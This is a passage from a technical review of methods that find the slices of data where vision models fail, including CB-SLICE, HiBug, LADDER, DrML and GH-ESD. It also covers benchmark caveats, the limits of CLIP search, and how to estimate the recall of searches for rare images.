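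A shared cause does not always produce a group that a person could describe. InfEmbed found an ImageNet slice that mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. The most harmful training images all contained a clock hand, which the model apparently confused with a snake. Nobody would have listed "snakes and clocks" as a test condition, and the finding would be hard to turn into a requirement for the next model. InfEmbed also needs the model's parameters and training data, while Domino needs only the predictions, so it can test a model that someone else runs.

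*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) introduces MCSD, which measures a group's coherence from the geometry of the data because precision-at-10 requires known slices. Similar images often lie along a curved surface in an embedding. For example, street scenes might form a curve from afternoon through dusk to midnight. A group that follows a stretch of the curve can be coherent even if it does not fit inside a round or oval region. MCSD searches for groups with both high coherence by this measure and high error. An engineer can calculate the measure on new data, but a high value shows only that the images lie close together in the embedding, not that a person can tell what they share.

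### Grouping errors by the model's own concepts

Domino gets its descriptions from CLIP rather than from the classifier under test, so a phrase can describe a group of errors well without being related to their cause. CB-SLICE, the 2026 method by Konforti and colleagues, tries to address this problem by using a concept bottleneck model. The first stage of such a model, the encoder, predicts concepts that people can understand, such as "medium size" or "black bill". The second stage predicts the class from those concepts alone.

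A tester can intervene on such a model by switching one concept on or off and seeing how the answer changes. CB-SLICE uses interventions to choose the concepts that matter most for the errors. For concept *i* on one image, the score is

$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\, D(\hat y_{\text{off}} \,\|\, \hat y) + \hat c_i\, D(\hat y_{\text{on}} \,\|\, \hat y)$$

Here *ĉᵢ* is the encoder's probability that the concept is present, *ŷ* is the original set of class probabilities, and *D*, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new class probabilities are from the original ones.

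Suppose the model calls a landbird a waterbird with 90% confidence, and the encoder gives "medium size" a probability of 0.9. In Konforti and colleagues' models, the second stage receives only a yes or no for each concept. It already receives a yes for "medium size", so switching the concept on changes nothing. Switching it off lowers the probability of "waterbird" to 40%, which gives a divergence of 0.75. The encoder gives a 0.1 probability that "medium size" is absent, so the concept's score is 0.1 × 0.75, or 0.075. For each class, CB-SLICE averages each concept's scores over all the errors and keeps the ten concepts with the highest averages.

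The formula measures how much the answer depends on a concept, not whether the encoder got the concept wrong. It also gives little weight to confident mistakes. If the encoder had given "medium size" a probability of 0.99, the score would have been only a tenth as large, even though the concept would have been just as responsible for the error.

CB-SLICE then fits a mixture model to the encoder's scores for the chosen concepts, using only mispredicted images. Two extra terms favour groups whose images have the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. For example, one group might contain small landbirds that the encoder classified as medium-sized.

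To save engineers from reading every group, CB-SLICE ranks them by

$$\left(1 - e^{-N/\tau}\right) \times \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(1 - \frac{H}{\ln L}\right) + \frac{1 + s}{2}\right]$$

where *N* is the number of errors in the group, *H* is the entropy of their wrong answers, *L* is the number of classes, *s* is the average cosine similarity between the members and the group's centre, and τ controls the penalty for small groups. The entropy is zero when all the errors share the same wrong answer. Consider a group of 20 errors, 18 of them "waterbird" and 2 "landbird", with a similarity of 0.8. If τ is 10, it scores 0.62. A group of three errors with identical answers and a similarity of 0.95 scores only 0.26, because three images can easily look alike by chance.

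Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on Waterbirds, celebrity portraits, photographs of cats and dogs, and pairs of handwritten digits that a model had to add. In the cat and dog images, cats usually appear indoors and dogs outdoors. The table gives precision-at-10 for bottleneck models whose two stages the team trained one after the other.

| Test set | Domino | GEORGE | Spotlight | CB-SLICE |
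|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| Celebrity portraits | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Sums of digits | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Part of CB-SLICE's lead over Domino comes from the set-up, as Konforti and colleagues acknowledge. CB-SLICE groups only the model's errors, while Domino has to find the weak slices among all the images. On Waterbirds, the two known weak slices make up 5% of the images but, going by the reported accuracies, about 44% of the model's roughly 115 errors. Sorting those errors into ten groups at random would score about 0.4. CB-SLICE scores much higher, but its small lead over Domino on Waterbirds is weak evidence that it clusters better.

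Because CB-SLICE leaves out the images the model got right, every group it returns has an error rate of 100%, however rarely the model fails on that kind of image. The engineer still has to measure the real error rate on new images that fit the group's description.

### Are CB-SLICE's explanations faithful?

For each group, CB-SLICE lists a few concepts as keywords, along with whether the encoder predicted them correctly. Konforti and colleagues argue that these keywords are more faithful than text from an outside model, meaning that they better describe what led the model being debugged to its answer. Some of their examples are persuasive.

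In one group, the model gave 5 instead of 6 as the sum of two digits. The keywords showed that it had misread the 3 on the right as a 2. In another group, it recognised both digits correctly but still gave the wrong sum, because that pair was rare in the training data. An engineer could add more varied images of the digit 3 for the first group and more examples of the rare pair for the second. A text description of the images would not show which stage had failed.

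The Waterbirds example is less clear. CB-SLICE attributed the errors in a group of landbirds misclassified as waterbirds to "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, so the mistake is plausible. The model was also right about some 80% of landbirds on water, so the background alone cannot explain the errors. But the keyword does not show why the encoder got the size wrong. The water behind the bird could have caused the size error, in which case the background would still be the underlying problem.

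CB-SLICE chooses keywords for a group by switching each concept on and off and measuring how much the image's membership of the group changes. It measures the effect on the model's answer only at an earlier step, to decide which concepts to cluster. A keyword can therefore be typical of a group without being the main reason for the wrong answers. A direct test would correct the keyword concepts by hand and count how many errors disappear, compared with correcting other concepts. Konforti and colleagues instead support their claim with examples and counts from the data, and judge the explanations of previously unknown slices only by inspection.

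Even a faithful explanation applies only to the bottleneck model. Most classifiers in use are ordinary networks, so an engineer would have to train a bottleneck model as a substitute, which may fail more often or for different reasons. Konforti and colleagues report widely differing accuracies on the known weak slices.

| Weak slice | Ordinary network | Bottleneck, stages trained in turn | Bottleneck, stages trained together |
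|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 75.0% | 47.7% | 63.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 83.2% | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| Cats outdoors | 68.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Dogs indoors | 76.0% | 48.0% | 42.0% |

A developer who plans to deploy a bottleneck model does not have this problem but would have to accept lower accuracy on these slices. Konforti and colleagues note that the gap between the two kinds of model is narrowing and that a developer can build a bottleneck on top of an existing network.

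CB-SLICE also needs labeled concepts. For Waterbirds, it used 112 existing annotations of bird features and four backgrounds. For the cats and dogs, CLIP labeled the concepts, so the method relied on an outside model, which it was meant to avoid. If the true cause of an error is not among the concepts, CB-SLICE cannot give it as a keyword.

### What clustering misses

Clustering can miss even a large weak slice when the embedding leaves out the cause of the errors. Suppose a hospital takes 10% of its X-rays with an old scanner, and a model is wrong on 30% of those images and 5% of the others. If the embedding does not encode the scanner type, every cluster will have about the same mix of scanners and an error rate of about 7.5%, so none will look weak. Domino could use the labels and predictions to group the errors, but only about 40% of them would come from the old scanner, and the group's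 average embedding would not point towards any phrase about scanners.

Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that CLIP is likely to represent specialised images such as X-rays poorly. They trained separate embeddings on X-rays and doctors' reports, but this works only if the reports mention the relevant properties, and a doctor might describe a drain without mentioning the scanner. They also ask whether an embedding trained on web data might make weaknesses on underrepresented groups of people harder to find. InfEmbed needs no outside embedding, so it may find some slices that CLIP would miss.

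An engineer who runs one of these methods and finds nothing therefore has little evidence that the model is sound. Eyuboglu and colleagues worry that Domino could give users a false sense of security and recommend also testing every model on accurately labelled, representative images.

An algorithm cannot find a failure that is absent from the test images, whichever embedding it uses. Wang and colleagues call this a major limitation of InfEmbed, and Zhang and colleagues make the same point about slice discovery in general. If one street image in 20,000 shows an overturned lorry, a test set of 10,000 images has a 61% chance of containing none. Even one or two such images would be too few to form a cluster, so the engineer has to suspect the problem first and then look for more examples.

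## How do language models propose and test descriptions of failures?

Domino groups images first and then looks for words to describe each group, but the descriptions do not always make sense. *HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) gives "a photo of skiing at sandal" as an example of what this kind of search can return. An engineer can avoid the problem by first writing a description, such as "bicycle partly hidden by a person", then finding the objects that match it and checking whether the model makes more errors on them than on other objects.

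Testing named slices works the same way, but a person has to think of the descriptions and label the images. The newer methods get most of their descriptions from a language model and often use a vision-language model to match them to images. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so it can answer a question about a photograph, such as "Does a person hide part of this bicycle?"

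### Tagging every image

HiBug fills in a table of properties for every image and then looks for weak combinations. For a classifier that detects lipstick, it works like this:

1. The user asks ChatGPT for properties that describe a person's appearance. ChatGPT suggests age, hair colour, skin tone and so on.
2. BLIP, a vision-language model, looks at a few representative images and supplies the possible values, such as "blonde" and "brown".
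3. BLIP gives every image one value for each property.
4. HiBug groups the images that share the same values and reports the groups with low accuracy.

HiBug also suggests a cause. If few training images match the description, it labels the slice a rare case. If a property strongly predicts the classifier's answer, as when "male" predicts "no lipstick", it reports a spurious correlation.

Chen and colleagues tested HiBug on Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmark of classifiers with planted weaknesses. HiBug named the right feature, or a synonym, for 73% of the spurious correlations and 67% of the rare slices. Domino's top description was right in about 40% of cases, but the comparison is biased towards HiBug because Chen's team tested only correlations above 0.7, left out 19 of the 118 rare slices as unsuitable, and did not penalise wrong answers.

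HiBug's slices were also tested on new images. The lipstick classifier was right on 90.7% of images overall. On the slices where its accuracy had originally been at least 20 points lower, it was right on 80.4% of new images, a gap of about 10 points. The gap had shrunk by about half or more, as usually happens when a search picks the worst of many small groups. In a task with 200 kinds of shop product, the gap on new images was 24 points, so those weaknesses were probably real.

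*HiBug2*, the 2025 successor, also covers the background and the image as a whole. It asks GPT how the images in a pair differ and which properties could make two classes hard to tell apart. It then searches combinations of three tags and reports any slice of at least ten images on which the model scores at least 0.2 below its average. It found 384 to 1,086 weak slices in each of three bear classifiers, and 2,014 to 4,808 in each of four detectors of cars and pedestrians.

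4,808 slices are too many to investigate, and some of them will be due to chance. If a classifier is right 85% of the time, its accuracy will be at least 20 percentage points lower than that on about 5% of ten-image groups with no real weakness. A search through 10,000 such groups would return about 500.

Tags can also be wrong. HiBug2 argues that a few wrong tags will hardly change a slice's average, and reports "minimal issues" with GPT's output. But if each of three tags is right for 90% of images, independently of the others, all three are right for only 73%. Some of the CLIP tags that Gannamaneni and colleagues checked were right far less than 90% of the time.

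*Demonstration of VCR* (Xu, Dhanani and colleagues, 2024) presents VCR, a tool for debugging object detectors. VCR gets its properties from the images instead of from a language model. One model cuts each image into segments, such as a wheel or a patch of pavement, and another computes an embedding for each segment. VCR clusters the embeddings into concepts and names each concept with the nearest label from a list. It then records in a table which concepts overlap each box, along with the box's size, its shape and how many other boxes are near it. Searching this table might show that the detector places boxes badly on objects that overlap three person segments and no car segments.

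This approach can reveal a concept that ChatGPT would not have suggested. The labels can be wrong, though, so users can rename concepts, for example from "pavement_3" to "sidewalk". Xu and colleagues demonstrate the tool on everyday photographs and driving scenes but do not measure how many of its slices are real.

### Hypotheses from doctors' reports

ChatGPT's suggestions in HiBug depend only on the task, so every lipstick classifier gets much the same list. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, start from the errors of the classifier under test. For collapsed lungs, the steps are:

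1. Translate the classifier's internal activations for each X-ray into a joint image-text embedding.
2. Average the embeddings of the collapsed lungs that the classifier found, and subtract the average of those it missed.
3. Retrieve the 100 sentences from a collection of radiology reports that lie furthest in this direction. Several mention chest tubes.
4. Give the sentences to a language model, GPT-4o, which suggests what the classifier may depend on and writes test sentences for each suggestion.
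5. Score every X-ray by its similarity to the test sentences. If the classifier does much worse on the X-rays with low scores, report them as a weak slice.

LADDER rediscovered the chest-drain problem this way. The classifier detected about 98% of the collapsed lungs that LADDER matched to tubes and 31% of the others. GPT-4o received no images, and using language models cost about $28 for the whole project.

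The 31% is probably too low. LADDER uses the classifier's own activations to judge whether a tube is present, and it chose the tube sentences because they point from wrong answers towards right ones. X-rays that score low on those sentences would therefore tend to be errors even if the tubes had no effect. Elsewhere in the paper, Ghosh and colleagues report that the same type of classifier is 60% accurate on collapsed lungs without tubes, which is still a serious weakness.

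The language model can also read the technical data stored with an image. For a mammogram classifier, it suggested testing patient age and the file's brightness format. Accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and the rest, and by 10 points between two formats that store brightness in opposite directions. Clustering could easily miss the gap between formats.

LADDER's search of reports depends on what doctors mention in them, as do the embeddings that Eyuboglu and colleagues trained on X-rays. Its lead over other methods is also uncertain. LADDER beat Domino and FACTS on all six datasets in Ghosh and colleagues' tests, but when Zhang and colleagues at Apple later ran it on NICO++, its precision-at-10 was 0.32 to 0.54, better than Domino but worse than FACTS.

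### Sentences in place of images

All of these methods need images of the failure, but engineers can test some classifiers with a sentence instead. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) presents one such method, DrML, for classifiers that take CLIP's image embeddings as input. The engineer gives the classifier the embedding of "a photo of a duck in a forest" in place of an image embedding and checks whether it still predicts "waterbird". The engineer could test a gun classifier of this type on "a boy holding a clarinet like a rifle" without finding such a photograph.

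It is surprising that this works, because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions. The DrML team found that the offset between a picture and its caption is nearly the same for every pair. If *x* is an image's embedding, *y* its caption's and *g* the offset, then *x* = *y* + *g*, and a linear classifier with weights *w* and constant *b* calculates

$$w \cdot x + b \;=\; w \cdot y + w \cdot g + b$$

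Images hardly differ from one another in the direction of *g*, so that direction does not help the classifier tell classes apart. Training normally penalises weights that do not help, which pushes *w* · *g* towards zero. The classifier then produces nearly the same output for the caption as for the image. Subtracting the average image embedding from each image embedding, and the average text embedding from each text embedding, brings the two outputs closer together.

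DrML compared the scores predicted from sentences with accuracy on real images for two classifiers. One sorted birds, and the other, trained only on orange triangles and green squares, sorted simple shapes.

| Slice | Predicted from sentences | Measured on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 33% | 32% |
| Landbirds on water | 70% | 65% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93% | 95% |
| Green triangles | 16% | 6% |
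| Orange squares | 30% | 3% |
| Pink triangles | 50% | 99% |

The predictions for birds are close to the real performance. For pink triangles, the predictions from sentences show a serious weakness that does not exist, yet the team lists this slice among its correct findings. Across all slices in three datasets, the rank correlation between predicted and real performance was 0.56 to 0.70. The predictions are good enough for choosing which photographs to collect next, but they cannot replace a test on images.

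The substitution does not work for a classifier that never used a joint embedding. It also fails for subjects CLIP has learned little about, and for properties that are hard to put into words, such as texture and the angle of an object.

### How GH-ESD tests a description

GH-ESD, which Zhang and colleagues at Apple published in December 2025 and have since revised, applies the describe-first approach to object detection and segmentation. It gets its descriptions in two ways. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads a short summary of the task and lists situations in which a detector might miss a bicycle or mistake something else for one, such as "bicycle lying on the ground" and "bicycle at night". Separately, a vision-language model writes captions for objects in a sample of the images. The language model then turns each detail that recurs in the captions, such as "hidden by a car" or "hidden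 by a person", into a description.

GH-ESD then compares every description with every object the detector found or missed, and with every region where it reported something that was not there. Descriptions can therefore explain false positives (for example, "dumpster that looks like a truck") as well as misses.

For the comparison, a smaller vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, receives the image, the coordinates of the object and the description, and has to answer yes or no. Before it answers, the model gives every possible word a number, and a higher number makes the word more likely. GH-ESD turns the numbers for "yes" and "no" into a matching score between 0 and 1:

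$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If "yes" gets 3 and "no" gets 1, the score is 0.88. The team also tried two alternatives, asking the model to write a score itself and letting it answer "not sure". On part of the benchmark, these reached 0.23 and 0.18 on the team's measure of precision, compared with 0.47 for the formula.

HiBug2 would now compare the slice's average with a fixed limit. GH-ESD instead tests whether errors become more common as the match improves:

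1. Keep the objects with a score above 0.5 and sort them by score.
2. Slide a window along the list and fit a straight line to errors and scores inside each window.
3. Take the steepest upward slope, and keep the description if it exceeds 0.2.

Suppose the detector misses 10% of the bicycles with scores around 0.55 and 40% of those with scores around 0.95. The miss rate rises by 0.30 as the score rises by 0.40, a slope of 0.75, so GH-ESD keeps the description. If the vision-language model had assigned high scores at random, errors should not rise with the score. GH-ESD rejected "very distant cars" because the trend was inconsistent, and it had too few examples of cars behind trees to reach a conclusion.

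The trend test can miss real weaknesses. If a detector mistakes 60% of dumpsters for trucks, and every dumpster scores above 0.9 whether or not the detector got it right, the line will be roughly flat even though the slice is very weak.

### Why detection needs a score for each object

Scoring whole images suits a classifier, which gives one answer per image, but a detector may have to find twelve people in one street photograph. If it misses only the person behind a bicycle, its error rate on the image is 8%, which looks unremarkable. If a method instead counts any image with a mistake as an error, it groups the eleven people the detector found with the one it missed. Either way, the engineer cannot tell whether the bicycle contributed to the miss.

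Zhang and colleagues compared scoring each face with scoring whole images for one description, "faces partially hidden by objects". Precision-at-10 was 0.80 for faces and 0.60 for whole images, and the slope fell from 1.32 to 0.84. The difference in precision is only two items out of ten, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how large it usually is.

### The GESD benchmark

The benchmarks in the previous section consist of classifiers, so the Apple team built GESD, a benchmark for detection and segmentation. They ran four detectors and a segmentation model on 12,116 public images of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Three experienced researchers studied the mistakes and wrote 21 descriptions of recurring failures for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the descriptions and correcting boxes and outlines.

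The table compares GH-ESD with HiBug2 on the detection slices. The team ran HiBug2 with two language models, including the one that GH-ESD uses, and the table gives both results where they differ.

| Measure | HiBug2 | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision-at-5 | 0.73 and 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Precision-at-10 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Precision-at-20 | 0.53 and 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Precision-at-10, false positives | 0.51 | 0.64 |
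| Precision-at-10, misses | 0.72 | 0.79 |

HiBug and FACTS, which needed adapting, reached a precision-at-10 of about 0.3. GH-ESD's lead over HiBug2 is very small for the top five objects and grows further down the list. Most of GH-ESD's success comes from the language model's general knowledge. Descriptions based on that knowledge alone score 0.62, compared with 0.21 for descriptions based on captions alone.

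GH-ESD's shorter output may matter more to an engineer than its precision. It returned 102 slices, while HiBug2 returned 3,666. Of GH-ESD's descriptions, 74% matched one of the experts' failures, against 36% of HiBug2's, and they covered 90% of the experts' list, against 71%. A combination of tags such as "bicycle" and "partly hidden" does not record what hides the bicycle, whereas a sentence does. (The team later used the slice "bicycle partially occluded by a person" to retrain a detector.)

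However, Gemini both wrote GH-ESD's descriptions and judged which descriptions matched, so its judgments may have favored its own wording. The instructions for judging matches also used one of the benchmark's matches, a tilted face, as an example. Judgments from people who did not know which method had produced each description would be more convincing.

### Would GH-ESD do as well in practice?

The last step in building GESD makes the task easier than real debugging. For every object outside the 42 slices, the team replaced the model's prediction with the ground truth. This keeps a method from being penalized for finding a real weakness that the experts had not listed. But it also removes all the ordinary mistakes, which in practice make up much of the list of errors and can look like a pattern by chance.

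The clean-up probably explains some odd matches. One expert slice contains 25 aeroplanes that the model outlined too large because they were partly hidden. GH-ESD's best match was "airplanes with custom paint jobs", which had a precision-at-10 of 0.9. Once the team had removed all other aeroplane errors, almost any description that led to badly outlined aeroplanes would have scored well. Similarly, "out of focus person" scored 0.9 for people whom the detectors missed inside cars. An engineer who trusted that description would collect blurred photographs when the detector needed pictures of people inside cars.

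Ordinary errors also make the trend test less reliable. Suppose a detector misses 20% of objects whatever their score, and 100 objects have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. A line fitted to all of them will have a slope above 0.2 nearly a quarter of the time by chance. GH-ESD looks at many windows and keeps the steepest slope, which makes a steep slope by chance more likely. Narrow windows are especially risky because a couple of errors at the upper end can produce a very steep line.

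Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures whether two quantities tend to rise together, and kept a description only if the correlation was at least 0.5 and statistically significant. F1, a single number that combines precision and recall, was 0.78 with this stricter test and 0.77 with the slope. The result also held when they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to correct for the number of descriptions tested. GH-ESD's score on the benchmark therefore does not depend on the steepest-slope rule. But both tests ran on data without ordinary errors, so the comparison does not show how many false findings either would produce on a real detector. The rank correlation is the safer choice until somebody measures that.

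### When the judge has the same blind spots

The vision-language model judges what each image shows, and it can make the same mistakes as the model under test. Different models often fail on the same images. HiBug2 compared the worst tenth of the slices for four detectors of different designs and found an average overlap of 86%. For three classifiers, the overlap was 31%. HiBug2 suggests that detectors share failures because some objects are hard to see, and such objects may be hard for the vision-language model too.

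Suppose 100 pedestrians stand in deep shadow and a detector misses 50 of them. When the judge picks out pedestrians who match "person in deep shadow", it recognises 45 of the 50 that the detector found but only 20 of the 50 that the detector missed, because those are the darkest. The slice then contains 65 pedestrians and 20 misses, an error rate of 31% instead of 50%. GH-ESD's trend test could fail completely, since the darkest pedestrians get the lowest scores and errors therefore fall as the score rises. GH-ESD gives the judge each person's coordinates, which should help unless the person is too dark to make out.

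Shared blind spots can also affect the list of descriptions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that HiBug will not find failures connected with a property the language model overlooks. Ghosh and colleagues warn that CLIP and language models carry biases from their training data into LADDER's results. GH-ESD found no slice for one of the segmentation failures that experts had identified, surfboards lying on land.

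A more capable judge would reduce these errors, though perhaps not by much. On NICO++, GPT-4o raised GH-ESD's precision-at-10 from 0.69 to 0.71 but took 5 minutes per 1,000 images instead of 10 seconds. *FuzzingRL* (2026) looks for faults in vision-language models directly by automatically varying the wording of questions. The failures it looks for include contradictory answers to equivalent questions and mistaking an object's apparent size for its distance. An engineer can check a judge the same way, by asking about "bicycle partly hidden by a person" and "person standing in front of a bicycle" and comparing the scores.

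*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains an agent to ask a vision-language model questions that the model will get wrong. The agent moved from simple questions to harder ones and caused 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative. Another vision-language model checks the answers for failures, so a mistake that both models make can go unnoticed.

Choosing and testing descriptions on the same images is a separate problem that a better judge would not solve. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) treats LADDER and HiBug2 as useful sources of candidates, provided the user keeps proposing descriptions separate from validating them. LADDER uses the classifier's errors to pick its sentences, so its slices need to be tested on fresh images. A language model writes GH-ESD's general-knowledge descriptions without access to the errors, but GH-ESD still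 selects the ones with the strongest trends.

People can check the judge by sampling its answers. At five seconds per object, looking at 60 matched objects for each description would take about 8.5 hours for GH-ESD's 102 slices and about 305 hours for HiBug2's 3,666. The sample should also include objects the judge rejected, because those will include the pedestrians it failed to see in the shadows.

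## How are rare cases found in unlabelled images, or made when none exist?

An engineer who suspects that a detector fails on overturned lorries needs pictures of them. If one street image in 20,000 shows one, an archive of 1,000,000 unlabelled images should contain about 50. Looking through the whole archive at five seconds per image would take nearly 1,400 hours. A similarity search can find some of the 50 within minutes, but it may miss most of them without the engineer noticing.

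### Embedding search

The engineer usually works in a loop:

1. Use a model such as CLIP to compute an embedding for every image in the archive.
2. Store the embeddings in an index built for fast searching.
3. Query the index with the embedding of an image that the detector got wrong, or of a sentence such as "an overturned lorry".
4. Review the most similar images and keep the real matches.
5. Label the matches and run the detector on them.
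6. Use the new failures as queries, or reword the sentence, and search again.

Search programs commonly rank images by cosine similarity, as *Beyond Resolution* (2026) explains. For a query *q* and an image *x*, it is

$$\cos(q, x) = \frac{q \cdot x}{\|q\|\,\|x\|}$$

As an example with only two numbers per embedding, suppose the query is (0.6, 0.8), image A is (0.8, 0.6) and image B is (1, 0). All three have a length of 1, so dividing by their lengths changes nothing. Image A scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and image B scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60, so A ranks first.

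Comparing a query with 1,000,000 embeddings of 512 numbers takes about half a billion multiplications, which a modern computer can do in under a second. For billions of images, engineers use an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which skips most of the comparisons. One common type divides the embeddings into cells of similar images. If 1,000,000 images fill 1,000 equal cells, the program can compare the query with the centre of each cell and then with the images in the ten nearest cells. That takes 11,000 comparisons instead of 1,000,000, but the program misses any match in the other cells. An engineer can estimate how many matches the index misses by running a few queries with and without it.

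An image the model got wrong makes a good search query when nobody knows what caused the failure. However, its embedding reflects everything in the picture, so a photograph of an overturned lorry on a motorway at dusk may retrieve mostly motorways at dusk. A text query can describe only the overturned lorry. CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space, so image and text queries produce scores on different scales and need different cut-offs.

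The same kind of search can test a guess about the cause of an error. *VibE* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which an engineer types a suspected cause, uses CLIP to find images that show it and checks whether errors are more common among them. The team had interviewed seven computer-vision engineers at a technology company and found that they seldom did such checks and often went straight from a guess to changing the model or the data.

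### Estimating what the search missed

A search can return only correct matches and still miss most of the rare cases in an archive. Suppose an engineer searches 1,000,000 images for people pushing bicycles at night and finds 40, all correct. The engineer then checks a random sample of 2,000 images from the same archive and finds 2 more. That rate suggests the archive contains about 1,000 matches, so the search found only about 4% of them.

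The 960 images that the search missed probably differ from the 40 it found. A search tends to return the clearest examples, which are also the easiest for a detector. If the detector misses 10% of the people in the 40 images and 50% of those in the other 960, the engineer will record an error rate of 10% when the true rate is about 48%.

The estimate of 1,000 matches is very uncertain because it depends on two images. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of about 270 to 3,600 matches, or a recall of 1% to 15%. The formula is only approximate for such small counts. The exact binomial method gives a wider range of about 120 to 3,600 matches, or a recall of 1% to 33%, so the search missed about two-thirds of the matches even at the top of that recall range.

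A random sample of 20,000 images with 20 matches would narrow the interval to about 650 to 1,500, but reviewing it would take 28 hours. Comparing two searches is faster. If one finds 40 matches, another finds 30, and 12 appear in both, the standard estimate of the total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. This assumes the searches are independent, but two queries to the same embedding tend to find the same easy images and miss the same hard ones, so the archive could still contain 1,000 matches.

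If further rounds of a search find nothing new, it may only have run out of easy matches, so that alone is not a good reason to stop.

### Where text queries go wrong

If an engineer studying the chest-drain problem uses a CLIP-style embedding to search for "a collapsed lung without a chest drain", the search could easily return X-rays with drains. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP searches return images containing what the query excludes. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that CLIP was right about a negated object almost exactly when it failed to recognise the object. So if CLIP recognises umbrellas 90% of the time, it will be right about "no umbrella" only about 10% of the time.

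One likely reason is that people rarely write captions about what a picture lacks. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites earlier work that found negation in at most 0.7% of training captions.

Some test results may understate how poorly CLIP models handle negation. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), adding negated statements to the queries reduced recall@5, the share of queries with the right image among the top five results, by only 6.8% to 7.7% for three CLIP models. But these queries also described what the picture did contain, which may have been enough to find it, whereas the engineer's query depends on the phrase "without a chest drain". Methods designed for negation have helped a little. In *HANCLIP* (2026), the best model ranked the right image first for 46.3% of negated queries, up from 43.8% without the new method.

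It is safer to search for "a collapsed lung", score the results separately for "a chest drain" and remove those with high chest-drain scores. A vision-language model could also check the results, although it has weaknesses of its own.

Models also struggle with numbers and positions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* found that they count small numbers of objects better than large ones, and handle "on" and "under" better than "left" and "right". Captions again seem to be part of the reason. Annotators write "a group of" instead of counting, and they prefer "next to" because "left" depends on the viewpoint. Newer embeddings have improved. In *Readout Blindness* (2026), position estimates for household objects in the same test images contradicted the true arrangement 147 times with CLIP and 36 times with the newer SigLIP2. As the title suggests, the ordinary similarity score can still miss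 a direction that the image embedding contains.

Small objects are a particular problem for driving. The standard version of CLIP shrinks each image to 224 pixels on its shorter side, then crops the ends of the longer side. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a pedestrian 40 pixels tall shrinks to about 8 pixels, and anyone near the left or right edge is cropped out. Crowded scenes add to the problem. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) found that once an image contained more than six to eight objects, its embedding was no closer to the name of any one of them than the embedding of random noise was.

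The best CLIP model in *MSTAR* (2025) had a mean average precision of 8.1% when searching for small pieces of text in photographs, compared with 60.1% for a model built for that task. CLIP's accuracy also varied with the type of attribute in *Highlighting What Matters* (2025), where its top result was right for 91.5% of queries about one type but only 3.5% for others.

Cutting each frame into overlapping tiles and embedding every tile makes small objects easier to find, though ten tiles per frame means ten times as many embeddings. Embedding only the objects that a detector has boxed saves space, but if that detector is the one under test, the pedestrians it missed will have no boxes and so won't be embedded.

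Combining several objects in one query doesn't work well either. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026), averaging the text embeddings of all the objects in a scene gave a Recall@10 of 0.094, compared with 0.230 for an ordinary CLIP query.

### Searching without a query

An engineer can also look for unusual images without specifying what to look for. A simple outlier score is the average distance from an image to its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding. An ordinary street scene might score 0.2 and an overturned lorry 0.7. Frames from a dirty lens or a faulty camera will score highly too, so someone has to sort through the results. The score misses weak slices that are large enough to form a group. If an archive has 300 rainy-night images, each has many close neighbours and therefore a low score.

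*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) ranks driving scenes by how rare their contents are. A language model extracts the elements of each scene from written annotations, and a program gives each element a rarity score. In its usual form, the score for an element that appears in *n* of *N* scenes is ln(*N*/*n*). For example, in a set of 100,000 scenes, an element that appears in 20 would score 8.5, and an element that appears in 95,000 would score 0.05. The team ranked the scenes, checked them by hand and chose 1,000.

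This score lets an engineer see what makes a scene rare, which a distance in an embedding does not. But it depends on the annotations, and it can be low for a rare combination of common elements. For example, a child stepping out between two parked cars may be the most dangerous scene in the archive, yet it can score low because children and parked cars are both common.

Disagreement between models points more directly to errors. Suppose two detectors each miss 5 of every 100 pedestrians. If their errors are independent, the second detector will find nearly all of the pedestrians that the first one missed. If four of the pedestrians they miss are the same, comparing them reveals only one of the first detector's five misses. Shared failures are common, as HiBug2 found when it compared the worst slices of four detectors. A laser scanner is a better check on a camera-based detector because darkness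 affects the scanner much less than it affects the camera. A program can also use later video frames to find earlier misses. If a detector finds a pedestrian at 20 metres, the program can trace that person back through the video and check whether the detector missed them at 50 metres.

These methods only work on images that have reached the archive. A self-driving car produces about 4 terabytes of data per hour, according to the README of *RefAV*, a benchmark for searching driving data. Sending one hour of that data over a 100-megabit connection would take nearly 90 hours. Developers therefore install triggers, which are rules that decide which moments a car saves. A trigger might respond when the car brakes hard, when the driver takes over or when two sensors disagree. In *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026), a language model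 writes the triggers in a specialised programming language.

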